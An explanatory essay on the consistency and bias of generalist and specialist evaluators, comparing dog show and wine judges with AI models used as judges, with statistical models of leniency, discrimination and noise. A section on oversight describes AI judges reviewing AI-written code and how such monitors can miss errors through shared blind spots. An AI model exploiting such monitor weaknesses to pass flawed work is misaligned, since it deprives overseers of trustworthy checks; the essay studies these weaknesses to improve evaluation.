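# Consistency and Bias of Generalist and Specialist Evaluators

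## Generalist and specialist evaluators, human and artificial

An evaluator, or judge, is a person or an AI model that scores items, ranks them or chooses between them. Wine tasters, sports juries, grant reviewers and diagnosticians all do this work, and since 2023 language models, the programs behind chatbots, have done more and more of it. Generalist evaluators judge items from many fields without deep training in the one at hand, while specialists are trained in the field or task they judge. People affected by the verdicts tend to accuse generalists and specialists of different faults, and dog shows are a clear example.

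At a dog show, the judge compares each dog with its breed standard, a written description of how the breed should look, move and behave. Some judges are breeders of the breed they are judging, while others, called all-rounders, are approved to judge whole groups of breeds or every breed. Morgan-Jones (2012), in *Varying Focus*, criticizes breeder-judges for focusing on fine points and losing sight of the whole dog, and for following fashions such as longer necks and exaggerated angles. In one case, a novice breeder-judge gave first place in a breed to a dog whose hind legs were so badly formed that it had no drive from behind, and an all-rounder left it unplaced in the next round. According to Dog News' *When Judges Disagree* (2021), some exhibitors suspect all-rounders of wanting a generic dog. The American Kennel Club's *Dog Show Judges Use a Range of Techniques in Evaluating Dogs* adds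 that exhibitors complain about many-breed judges who hardly touch the dog, while new breeder-judges go over nearly every hair and get a reputation for not understanding the breed.

None of this has been measured. Morgan-Jones is also approved to judge two whole groups and Best in Show, the final round between winners of different breeds, so the case against the specialists comes from a generalist.

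People become specialists through both training and close experience with the subject. According to the American Kennel Club's *Becoming a Dog Show Judge*, before applying to judge, a breeder needs at least 12 years in the breed, five litters raised at home and four champions from those litters, and must also take tests on anatomy and ring procedure. To add another breed, the judge attends seminars, watches a large entry of the breed with a mentor, sits an interview and judges some assignments under observation. Judges can thus learn the new breed's standard without spending years living with the animals. Marx, in *Generic-Free Zone*, doubts that anyone can be an expert in all breeds, and reserves the term for people who have lived with a breed, raised it from puppyhood and shown it regularly. Marx still judges Best in Show, by asking how well each finalist represents its own breed, and notes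 that judges of that round often reread the winners' standards beforehand. A generalist can learn much of what a specialist knows if someone has written it down.

Specialist judges can have a personal stake in what they judge as well as knowledge of it. Dog News points out that a breeder who has struggled for years to produce good heads may overvalue a good head in the ring. New judges start with their own breed, usually while still exhibiting, so they mostly judge dogs they know, shown by people they know, according to Dog News (2021). The American Kennel Club expects breeder-judges to be harder on their own breed rather than favour it, because they see more of its faults.

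Whether an evaluator is a generalist or a specialist depends on the item being judged as much as on the evaluator. A Labrador breeder is a specialist when judging Labradors but close to a generalist when judging other sporting dogs.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers or other work. A language model takes in a text and produces a continuation, so anyone who wants a verdict from it has to write a text that calls for one. This text is the prompt. It contains instructions, the item to judge and often a form for the reply. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

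E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the item, C is the context (chiefly the instructions), ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P is the language model, and E is the evaluation that comes out: a number, a choice, a label or a sentence.

Model evaluators are commonly prompted in two ways. In pointwise scoring, the model grades one item by itself. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses the model as an expert evaluator and asks for step-by-step reasoning, then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the model sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Choosing is simpler than scoring, but it requires a second answer, and a preference alone doesn't show whether either answer is good. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on pointwise scoring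 because in much open-ended work there is no second answer, or the user needs a finer scale. Either kind of prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps most with facts the model may not reliably know.

Many prompts contain a rubric, a list of criteria for the score. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software library for grading with rubrics, allows criteria that take a yes or no, a grade on a scale, or a category. Each criterion can have its own weight, and some are penalties. A rubric for a summary of a court ruling might give three points for the correct outcome and two for the main reason, and subtract four for an invented quotation. The library also lets the judge return a verdict of "cannot assess" so that it doesn't have to guess. A rubric guides an AI judge roughly as a breed standard guides an all-rounder, and both leave room for disagreement. The standard of the American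 Staffordshire Terrier asks for a stocky but agile dog, and two judges who know the text by heart can still prefer different dogs.

Ordinary software then extracts the verdict from the model's reply. Some systems use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score instead of the single score it writes. If a model assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the system records 7.4, so two answers that would both have received a 7 may get different scores.

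The distinction between generalists and specialists also applies to these systems, though not perfectly. A generalist AI judge is a general-purpose model that works from instructions, so its user adapts it by changing C and leaves P unchanged. Developers build a specialist by changing P through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) divides the usual procedure into three steps. Developers collect instructions, responses and evaluations of those responses, choose a prompt format for scoring responses or choosing between them, and train the model to produce the evaluation when given the instruction and responses in that format.

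Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give a worked instance of the training. Their judges score answers from 0 to 9, and each training example carries a score that counts as correct. In the last stage of training, for the judges that reason before they score, the model earns a reward of

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the model's score, s is the correct one and 81 is the largest possible squared error on that scale. A judge that gives a 7 where the correct score is 5 earns 1 − 4/81, about 0.95. One that gives a 9 where the correct score is 0 earns nothing, and a reply that is not a valid score earns −1. Near misses cost very little under this rule.

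The source of the correct scores matters when comparing fine-tuned judges with human specialists. In the work of Liu and colleagues, a larger general-purpose model supplies these scores. Gu and colleagues describe several fine-tuned judges that learned from the verdicts of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, general models from 2022 and 2023. Unlike a dog breeder, who learns from dogs, a fine-tuned judge has often learned from a generalist model and may inherit its mistakes along with its skill.

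AI judges can also be "specialised" in two senses. A developer can train a model to judge in general, across all subjects, or adapt it to one subject, such as radiology. In *JudgePanel* (2026), developers combine the two by first training a general judge and then adapting it to a new domain with a small set of human-labelled examples, perhaps 200 to 500. Judges adapted to a subject are still rare in some fields. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 43 of 49 studies used judges with no medical specialisation. Some of the other six only told the model in the prompt to act as a medical expert, which does not change its training, so the judge is still a generalist.

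### Bias, poor discrimination and inconsistency

Bias, one of three ways a judge of either kind can fail, is a systematic error that repeats in the same direction. Specialists may favour or penalise their own field, and generalists may apply one field's norms to another. In an example from Dog News, "moderate" angulation, the angle at which the leg bones meet, means one thing to a judge who grew up with setters but should mean another for a Shar-Pei. AI judges can show position bias, a preference for an answer based on where it appears in the prompt. The harm a bias does depends on how evenly it applies. Adding a point only to setters can change the ranking, which would stay the same if every dog received the extra point.

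Discrimination here means the ability to give different scores to items of different quality. A judge who gives every essay seven out of ten is consistent and favours no essay, but his scores are useless for choosing between them.

A judge is inconsistent when its verdicts on the same item vary from one occasion to the next. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which repeated verdicts on the same items agree. Anyone can check it without knowing the right answers, but high reliability does not prove that a judge is good. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a judge that always chooses the first of two answers, which would be perfectly repeatable and have the maximum possible position bias. Averaging several verdicts from one judge reduces random variation but cannot remove a bias they all share.

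Dog show judges can disagree with one another even when each is entirely consistent. One judge may put head and movement first in a breed, while another puts size and proportions first, so they will place the same dogs differently at every show.

### Three meanings of "hard case"

A judge quoted in Dog News' *The Best Dog* says that one dog is sometimes far better than the rest but doesn't always win, because whoever is judging may, for instance, be a breeder who strongly dislikes its style. Without such a dislike, generalists and specialists should agree when the gap is that wide, so a test made up of easy cases will show little difference in how well they discriminate. Hard cases are more interesting, but people use "hard case" to mean at least three things.

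A case may be hard because the items being compared are nearly equal in quality. Judging such a case doesn't always require specialized knowledge. If two sprinters finish a hundredth of a second apart, for example, a good camera can show who won.

When judging answers requires deep knowledge, one answer can be much worse than another without most readers noticing. For example, if one of two fluent answers to a medical question contains a dangerous dose, a reader who does not know the drug will see nothing wrong with it.

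Liu and colleagues call work non-verifiable when nobody can directly check whether the output is correct or good. Creative writing is one example, and comparing the best Pekingese with the best Bloodhound is another. It is hard to test a judge on such work because a test needs a gold label, a verdict that counts as correct, and here that label has to come from another judge. The score then measures agreement with whoever supplied the labels, so a specialist who sees something the labellers missed will lose marks for it.

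The meanings overlap in practice, but they give different reasons to expect a gap between generalists and specialists. Generalists should be at the greatest disadvantage when the verdict depends on knowledge they lack. Specialists presumably notice finer differences in close calls, though personal preferences can also most easily decide the outcome in those cases. When there is no answer key, a generalist's distance from the subject may even help. Morgan-Jones credits experienced all-rounders with noticing that a breed is drifting towards extremes when its own breeders, who see the dogs every day, do not.

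### Why oversight depends on judges

These distinctions have become pressing because AI systems now produce more work than people can check. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged, and another Claude judge decides whether coding sessions succeeded. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. AI review of AI-written code is also common outside AI companies. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Most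 said developers still review AI-written code by hand, but 58% said they follow the intent of the code and not every detail.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote two definitions. One from 2016 concerns making good use of limited human supervision when training AI, and one from 2022 concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The first is roughly a problem of too much work, and the second of work that is too difficult. Bodkin and colleagues hold that volume will overwhelm human overseers well before difficulty does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states that human supervision breaks down both when an AI agent works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise.

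A person who oversees an AI system that writes code in the morning and drafts a toxicology report in the afternoon is a generalist for most of the day, whatever their training. Expert graders for each subject are slow and expensive, as Dev and colleagues note, so the work tends to go to a general-purpose model, which is also a generalist. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* describes a further danger in medicine. A judge from the same family as the model that produced the work shares its training data and therefore its gaps in knowledge, so both could miss a dangerous dose.

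Developers can correct for some known faults in a judge, for example by swapping the order of two answers or asking for the same verdict several times. Poor discrimination is harder to repair from outside, because a judge that cannot tell a sound safety test from a subtly broken one will not do so on a second reading either. It therefore matters whether breadth makes a judge worse at discrimination in the hard cases on which oversight depends. If so, a company that hands its review to one general model needs specialists for the work where an unnoticed error would do the most damage. Otherwise, the money is better spent on reducing the general judge's bias and inconsistency.

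## Measuring bias, discrimination and inconsistency separately

When one judge gives an essay 7 out of 10 and another gives it 5, the difference has several possible causes. The first judge may give high marks to everything, may like this essay's subject, or may have been in a good mood that day. A common statistical model keeps these causes apart by treating each score as a sum:

score = leniency + slope × true quality + personal taste + noise

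Leniency is the number of points a judge adds to every item's score, and it is negative for a severe judge. The slope is how many points the judge's score rises when an item's true quality rises by one. Personal taste is a judge's lasting like or dislike of a particular item, apart from its quality. Noise is the part of a judge's score for an item that changes from one occasion to the next. Its size is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a single score and the judge's long-run average for the item.

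In these terms, bias is leniency plus any pattern in taste, such as giving extra points to everything from the judge's own field, and inconsistency is noise. Discrimination depends on slope relative to noise. If a judge starts scoring every difference in quality as twice as large, but the noise also doubles, the judge tells items apart no better than before.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits nearly the same equation to AI judges that choose between two answers, A and B. In place of a score it uses the log-odds of the probability that the judge gives to A, a scale on which zero means an even chance:

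log-odds of A = a × q + b + δ + κ + noise

Here q is the direction and strength of the judges' shared preference, a is one judge's discrimination, and b is that judge's lean towards A regardless of the answers. When the researchers change the test conditions, δ is the resulting shift common to all judges and κ is one judge's departure from that shift.

### What repeats, panels and gold labels reveal

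Nobody can split a single score into leniency, quality, taste and noise, and each kind of extra data isolates only some of them. If a judge scores the same item twice, leniency, quality and taste are the same both times, so the two scores differ only because of noise. The variances of two independent errors add, so the standard deviation of these differences is √2 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single score. For example, if a judge's paired scores differ with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

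This works only if the judge doesn't remember the first score. Some AI judges also return the same verdict every time they receive the same prompt, so their measured noise would be zero. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) rewords the prompt and treats one judge's verdicts under the different versions as repeated measurements of the quality it finds in an item, with each version adding its own distortion.

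Having a judge score the same items twice cannot show whether the judge is lenient, since a lenient judge is lenient both times. Measuring leniency requires several judges to score the same items. *GIM* (2026), a test of language models marked by five AI judges, found that the judges' leniency differed by up to 1.10 units of log-odds, about a third of the whole range of ability. If researchers calibrate the test on one judge's scores, that judge's leniency becomes part of the apparent difficulty of the questions. If the judge is later changed, a higher score could mean either a stronger model or a more lenient judge, and the error reached 0.36 units. Fitting all five judges together allowed the researchers to subtract each one's leniency, which cut the error to 0.06 units or less, though the correction doesn't extend to a sixth judge.

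The calculation is circular at first sight, because estimating a judge's leniency requires the quality of the items, and estimating quality requires the leniency of the judges. Carayol and Jackson (2021), in *Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd*, solve for both at once. Their model is simpler than the one above: after putting all judges on a common scale, they write each rating as quality plus bias plus error. The estimates must then satisfy two conditions:

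- An item's quality is the weighted average of its ratings after subtracting each judge's bias, with a weight of 1/noise² for each judge.
- A judge's bias is the average difference between that judge's ratings and the estimated quality of the items.

Even when these conditions hold, adding one point to every item's quality and subtracting one from every judge's bias predicts exactly the same ratings, so the analyst has to fix a zero point by convention. The sets of items that different judges rate must also overlap. If only setter breeders judge setters and only terrier breeders judge terriers, high scores for setters could mean good setters or lenient judges, and collecting more ratings this way won't show which. This makes specialists particularly hard to compare.

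Even a large panel with plenty of overlap can only show how each judge compares with the others. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which fits a model of this type to panels of AI judges, notes that a bias shared by every member is counted as part of the work's estimated quality. Finding a shared bias requires gold labels from outside the panel, which many fields don't have. Carayol and Jackson define the "true quality" of a wine or a film as the average rating it would get from an infinite number of unbiased people, and a judge's accuracy as closeness to that consensus. They accept that a judge with low accuracy may have good taste in some other sense.

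| Part of the score | Data that isolate it |
|---|---|
| Noise | The same judge scores the same items again |
| Leniency and slope, relative to other judges | Several judges score the same items |
| Personal taste, relative to other judges | Several judges score the same items, and each does so more than once |
| Leniency and slope in absolute terms, and faults shared by all judges | Gold labels |

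### Three reasons for disagreeing with the panel

Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, applied this approach to judges at an American wine competition. They estimated each judge's bias (leniency), discrimination (slope) and variation (leftover scatter). They could then identify judges with unusual scoring patterns and say which characteristic made each one disagree with the others.

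An invented tasting of four wines shows why the cause matters.

| | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Wine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 80 | 84 | 88 | 92 |
| Judge A | 84 | 88 | 92 | 96 |
| Judge B | 83 | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Judge C | 85 | 79 | 83 | 97 |

Judge A is four points too lenient but has the wines in the right order, so the organisers can correct the scores by subtracting four. Judge B has a slope of one half. The order is still right, but only two points separate neighbouring wines, so even a little noise would upset it in a real tasting. Judge C has the correct average and a slope of 1 but ranks the worst wine second, which no adjustment of the scale can fix. If Judge C's errors are noise, a second tasting would help to average them out, but if they reflect taste, Judge C will repeat them. The organisers cannot tell noise from taste with one round of scores, so the estimate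 of variation includes any effect of a judge's taste.

Cao, Stokes and Zhang (2010) used the three characteristics to improve the ranking itself in a companion paper on grant reviews, *A Bayesian Approach to Ranking and Rater Evaluation*. Funders commonly add up the reviewers' scores for each application. The paper's three estimators, which account for each reviewer's skill, all ranked items substantially better than those sums did.

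### Kappa

Many studies report one figure per judge instead of estimating each term. Kappa, probably the most familiar of these figures, is agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each decide whether 100 applications should pass. They pass the same 40 and reject the same 30, so they agree on 70%. The first reviewer passes 60 in all and the second passes 50. If they had decided independently at those rates, we would expect both to pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the applications and both to reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, for a chance agreement of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

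Kappa can also measure agreement between one judge's verdicts on two occasions. For scores or medals, analysts often use a weighted version that counts large disagreements more than small ones. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, proposed a weighted kappa of 0.7 as the standard for an expert, which fewer than 30% of the judges in two earlier studies of consistency would have met.

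A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of items. If two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 applications and agree on 86%, they agree more often than the pair above, but their kappa is only 0.22 because they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa also combines the terms of the model into one number. It can be low because two judges rank items identically but use different pass marks, or because both are guessing.

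*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone choosing a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between them. Weighted kappa falls when a judge is too severe, but a kappa of 0.30 could result from either severity or poor ordering of the essays. On another collection of essays, pairs of trained human markers differed in average severity by no more than 1% of the score range, while the AI judges' spread was 15% to 33%.

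### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Kappa and correlation both need a second set of verdicts to compare with the first, and ideally that set would be correct. As *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out, correct answers are seldom available where experts work, which is why people need experts in the first place. The paper explores an index that requires only one judge who scores each item more than once, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

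CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

The numerator is usually the mean square between items, which measures how far apart the judge's average scores for different items are. The denominator is the mean square within items, which measures how much the judge's scores for the same item differ. If a judge scores three essays twice and gives 4 and 5 to the first, 6 and 7 to the second, and 8 and 9 to the third, the numerator is 8, the denominator is 0.5 and the index is 16. Another judge gives the essays 6 and 6, 6 and 7, and 7 and 7. This judge changed only one score and is more consistent than the first, but the average scores for the three essays are so close together that the index is only 3.

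The scoring model also shows what the index leaves out. For a judge who scores each item n times, with taste unrelated to quality, the index should come out at roughly

1 + n × (slope² × variance of quality + variance of taste) / noise²

CWS doesn't take leniency into account, so a judge who is 189 points too severe doesn't get a lower score for it. Its numerator reflects the judge's taste as well as the quality of the work, so a judge who reliably sorts essays by length will have a high CWS even if length has nothing to do with merit.

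Wine judging may provide an example of this. A research summary from UC Davis describes a study in which 64% of judges discriminated among red wines better than among whites. The researchers suggested that the judges may have used the colour of the reds as a cue to quality. Colour intensity tends to go with flavour in red wine, so colour may be a useful cue, but CWS would be just as high if it were not.

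The index can therefore miss expertise as well as bias. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in bad-weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. The geography students, who presumably know something about weather, may have told the scenarios apart reliably without knowing which ones endanger an aircraft. For comparing specialists with generalists, a high CWS is better treated as a minimum requirement than as proof of expertise.

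### The chance of ordering two items correctly

A funder with one grant left, or a developer choosing between two answers, mainly needs the judge to put the better item first. The scoring model gives the probability of that directly. Suppose a judge scores two items once each, and their true qualities differ by a certain gap. Leaving taste aside for the moment, subtracting the worse item's score from the better one's gives

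difference = slope × gap + (noise on the better item − noise on the worse item)

Leniency has cancelled. The bracket averages zero and has a standard deviation of noise × √2, for the same reason as in repeat tests. The judge is right whenever the difference is positive. If the noise follows a bell curve, the probability of this is

Φ(slope × gap / (noise × √2))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Φ(0) is 50%, so a judge with a slope of zero is guessing. If taste varies independently from item to item, it acts like extra noise in this formula, though repeated scoring does not reduce it.

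*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a similar formula for AI judges, with a logistic curve instead of a bell curve. The chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends on the judge's discrimination multiplied by the quality gap. An extended version lets discrimination vary with the length of the question. Discrimination could also vary with the question's field, which is how a specialist differs from a generalist in the following example.

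Suppose a generalist has a slope of 1 and a noise of 1 in every field, while a specialist has a slope of 1 and a noise of 0.5 in one field, but a slope of 0.5 and a noise of 1 outside it. These numbers and the two gaps, one wide and one narrow, are invented. Both items in each comparison come from the same field.

| Chance of choosing the better item | Gap of 2 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 92% | 64% |
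| Specialist, in the field | 99.8% | 76% |
| Specialist, outside the field | 76% | 57% |

The better judge overall depends on how many of the cases lie in the specialist's field. If that share is f, the specialist breaks even when

f × (chance in the field) + (1 − f) × (chance outside it) = generalist's chance

The break-even share f is about 68% for the wide gap but only about 36% for the narrow one. When the gap is wide, the generalist is already right 92% of the time, so the specialist can gain at most 8 points in the field but loses 16 outside it. When the gap is narrow, the specialist gains 12 points in the field and loses only 7 outside it, where neither evaluator does much better than chance. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the break-even share falls to one third.

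So a specialist who is useful for close calls can be a poor choice for general work. If half the cases were in its field, this specialist would choose correctly in 67% of close calls, compared with 64% for the generalist, but in only 88% of cases with wide gaps, compared with 92%. Mistakes on wide gaps also do more damage, because the judge has rejected something much better than what it chose.

The result depends on the invented slopes and noise levels. If training in one field did not worsen judgement in other fields, the specialist would never do worse than the generalist, and if it reduced noise only slightly, the break-even shares would rise. The percentage of correct choices between two items depends only on the ratio of slope to noise, so it cannot be used to estimate the two separately. For example, a judge with slope 2 and noise 1 orders items as well as one with slope 1 and noise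 0.5. A judge who applies a fixed pass mark also needs the right slope and leniency.

### A bonus for one's own field

Committees often have to compare items from different fields, such as a physics proposal and a history proposal. A judge's preference for their own field can then affect the result. When both items come from that field, the preference favours both equally and cancels out, so a test made up only of physics proposals cannot detect a physicist's favouritism towards physics.

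Take the case most favourable to the specialist, a judge who is equally sharp in both fields, with a slope of 1 and a noise of 0.5 throughout, but who adds a bonus to one of them. The chance of a correct choice is now

Φ((gap + bonus) / (noise × √2)) when the item from the judge's own field is better, and

Φ((gap − bonus) / (noise × √2)) when the other item is better.

With a gap of 0.5 and no bonus, the judge is right 76% of the time. A bonus of 0.5 raises this to 92% when the better item is from the judge's own field and lowers it to 50% when it is from the other field. If each field has the better item equally often, the average is 71%, still above the generalist's 64%. With a bonus of 1, the figures are 98% and 24%, and the average is 61%, so the sharper judge is now less accurate than the generalist. A bonus of about 0.87 cancels the judge's advantage at this gap, and a bonus of about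 1.3 cancels it at a gap of 2. An equal penalty on the judge's own field does the same harm but favors the other field.

The specialist in the earlier example, who is less sharp outside the field, has no advantage over the generalist in comparisons between fields, because one of the two items is always outside the specialist's field. If the items lie equally far above and below average quality, and the specialist scores average work the same in both fields, the specialist chooses correctly 63% of the time at the narrow gap and 91% at the wide one. Both figures are just below the generalist's, even without a bonus.

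AI judges can have a preference of the same mathematical form. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) models the log-odds that a judge prefers A as

(ability of A − ability of B) + position bias + (affinity for A − affinity for B)

Affinity here is the judge's tendency to favour a particular model, including its own output. The physicist's bonus is the same tendency applied to a field instead of a model.

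Bonuses are easier to correct than noise once someone has measured them. Carayol and Jackson give the example of a reviewer who rates all romantic comedies too highly. After enough ratings, an analyst can estimate the excess and subtract it. The reviewer's preferences among the comedies remain useful. To do this for a specialist judge, the analyst needs other judges' scores or gold labels for items inside and outside the judge's field.

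### When a reliability figure describes the test items

Gold labels are expensive, so developers have an incentive to look for a statistic they can calculate from an AI judge's ordinary verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how this can go wrong.

Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions, with a checklist of ten claims for each question. Each answer contained a random selection of the claims on its checklist. Zhu replaced many of the missing claims with distractors, which were sentences on the same topic that made a different or false statement. Because Zhu constructed the answers, the gold label for every claim in each answer was known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model, then judged which claims were present and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

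The statistic at issue is KR-20, a coefficient of internal consistency that psychologists developed for tests with right and wrong answers:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / s²)

K is the number of checklist lines, p is the share of answers that satisfy a given line, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one line also tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 on the AI judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold labels, which contain no errors. If a developer used the coefficient to measure the judge's reliability, a perfect judge would score almost the same as this one.

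This is because the formula adds up variation across answers and checklist lines but has no term for the judge, since only one judge took part. If all the answers are about equally good, their totals differ little and the coefficient is low however accurate the judge is. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72% and varied only how widely the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In another pair of simulations, a judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate had coefficients of 0.451 and 0.457, because the less accurate judge was marking a more varied set of answers.

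The match to within 0.001 was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's measured rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised it again. The statistic is therefore even less informative, because repeated mistakes can increase a judge's apparent reliability. The experiment used one model and an artificial task, so the error rate may not carry over to other judges, but the argument about the missing term doesn't depend on the model or the task.

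Zhu applies the same reasoning to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Rewording the prompt does provide information about the judge, but the reliability figure is the variation in quality among the items divided by that variation plus error, so a judge could fail because the items were too similar. Kappa and CWS also depend on the choice of items. A specialist tested on a narrow set of good work from one field may therefore appear less reliable than a generalist tested on good and bad work from many fields, even if the specialist is more accurate on every item.

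Gold labels made the judge's behavior much clearer. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators for an expansion valve the answer never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting them.

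For developers without gold labels, Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions, keeping the answers and checklists fixed, and measuring how much the scores change. Repeating the identical prompt is a poor substitute. In a small pilot, the judge gave the same scores both times, which made its reliability a perfect 1.000, but a bad judge would have got the same result. More than three rewordings are necessary, because in Zhu's simulations of studies with only three, the estimated effect of wording varied between studies by about as much as the effect itself.

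## Repeat tests, in which a judge scores the same item twice

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owns a winery in California, wondered how a wine like his could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him study how consistent its judges were. Pucilowski (2019) recalls in *Observations on Wine Judging* that the fair had previously required judges to pass a consistency exam, and doubts that any exam can identify good judges. After eight to ten years of testing, Pucilowski told fellow judges "you are NOT that consistent", referring to everyone who judges wine.

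### The California State Fair

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 expert judges each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight, or series, of 30 wines. Three of the glasses came from the same bottle, and the judges did not know which. Using one bottle ruled out differences between bottles, so a perfectly consistent judge would have given all three glasses the same score.

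About 10% of the judges, or roughly seven people a year, scored all three glasses within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Hodgson told The Observer, as quoted in InDaily's *Wine judging is not a science* (2013), that judges who were consistent one year "were ordinary the next year". Some of the consistent judges had probably been lucky, since judges with a lasting skill should have done well every year.

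In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) calculated the chance that a judge giving awards at random would pass their test, which requires similar awards for identical wines. They did this for stricter and looser definitions of "similar". A simplified version with four awards (none, bronze, silver and gold) illustrates the calculation. If a judge gives awards at random to three glasses of the same wine, with each award equally likely, all three awards match in 4 of the 64 possible cases, or 6%. The awards fall within two neighbouring award levels in 22 cases (34%) and include both a bronze and a gold in 18 cases (28%). If the judge instead gives bronze and silver 40% of the time each, and gold and no award 10% each, all three awards match 13% of the time and include both a bronze and a gold 18% of the time.

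By these rough figures, about as many State Fair judges stayed within one medal group as would have done so by guessing, but far fewer ranged from bronze to gold. Most of the judges were neither consistent nor guessing, and a newspaper could make them look better or worse by reporting only one of the two numbers.

Medal groups are also a crude measure of noise. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes an international 100-point scale on which bronze starts at 80, silver at 85 and gold at 90. A judge who scores the same wine 85, 87 and 89 gives it silver every time, while a judge who scores it 84, 85 and 86 gives it one bronze and two silvers, even though the second judge's scores are closer together.

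The same problem may help to explain another of Hodgson's results, that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. On the international scale, scores below 80 earn no medal, so a judge who gave a bad wine 65, 70 and 78 would award it nothing each time, while scores of 84, 87 and 90 would earn a good wine three different medals. Faults may also be easier to recognise than merits, but the medals alone cannot show how much this contributes to the consistency.

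Hodgson then used an analysis of variance to study whole panels. This method divides the variation in a set of scores according to its possible causes. If the wines differ in quality, their average scores should differ by more than noise alone would produce. If the judges' averages also differ by more than that, some judges are more lenient than others, and a wine's award depends partly on who tasted it. Of all the panels over the four years, only about half gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine.

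Hodgson makes wine and enters it in competitions, so he had a stake in the question. That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though his stake could hardly have changed the judges' scores, because they couldn't identify the glasses.

### Wine tasters in Australia and elsewhere

The largest comparable test had more favourable results. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawell and Godden, 2008) reports scores collected over 15 years from 571 people who took an advanced tasting course in Australia. The organisers hid pairs of identical wines in large flights of a single variety or style. The tasters knew their performance was being checked, but not which wines were used to check it. They scored overall quality out of 20, weighing its different aspects as they liked.

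Gawel and Godden measured consistency by the correlation between a taster's two rounds of scores, the average difference between the two scores for a wine, and how often both scores fell in the same quality category. They used all three because any one can mislead. If a taster gives three wines 14, 16 and 18 and later gives them 16, 18 and 20, the order is the same and the correlation is 1, but every score has risen by two points. If a taster gives 16, 16 and 17 and then 16, 17 and 16, the scores differ by less than a point on average, but the correlation is −0.5.

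Two thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation between their repeated scores for red wines, and half did for whites. This is a fairly weak test, since significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the correlation. Most tasters' repeated scores differed only slightly. Agreement on the category ranged from moderate to very high and was higher for reds. The results did not change systematically over the 15 years. Averaging the scores of three tasters made the verdicts on reds more consistent, as it should if much of the scatter is noise, but the improvement was less clear for whites.

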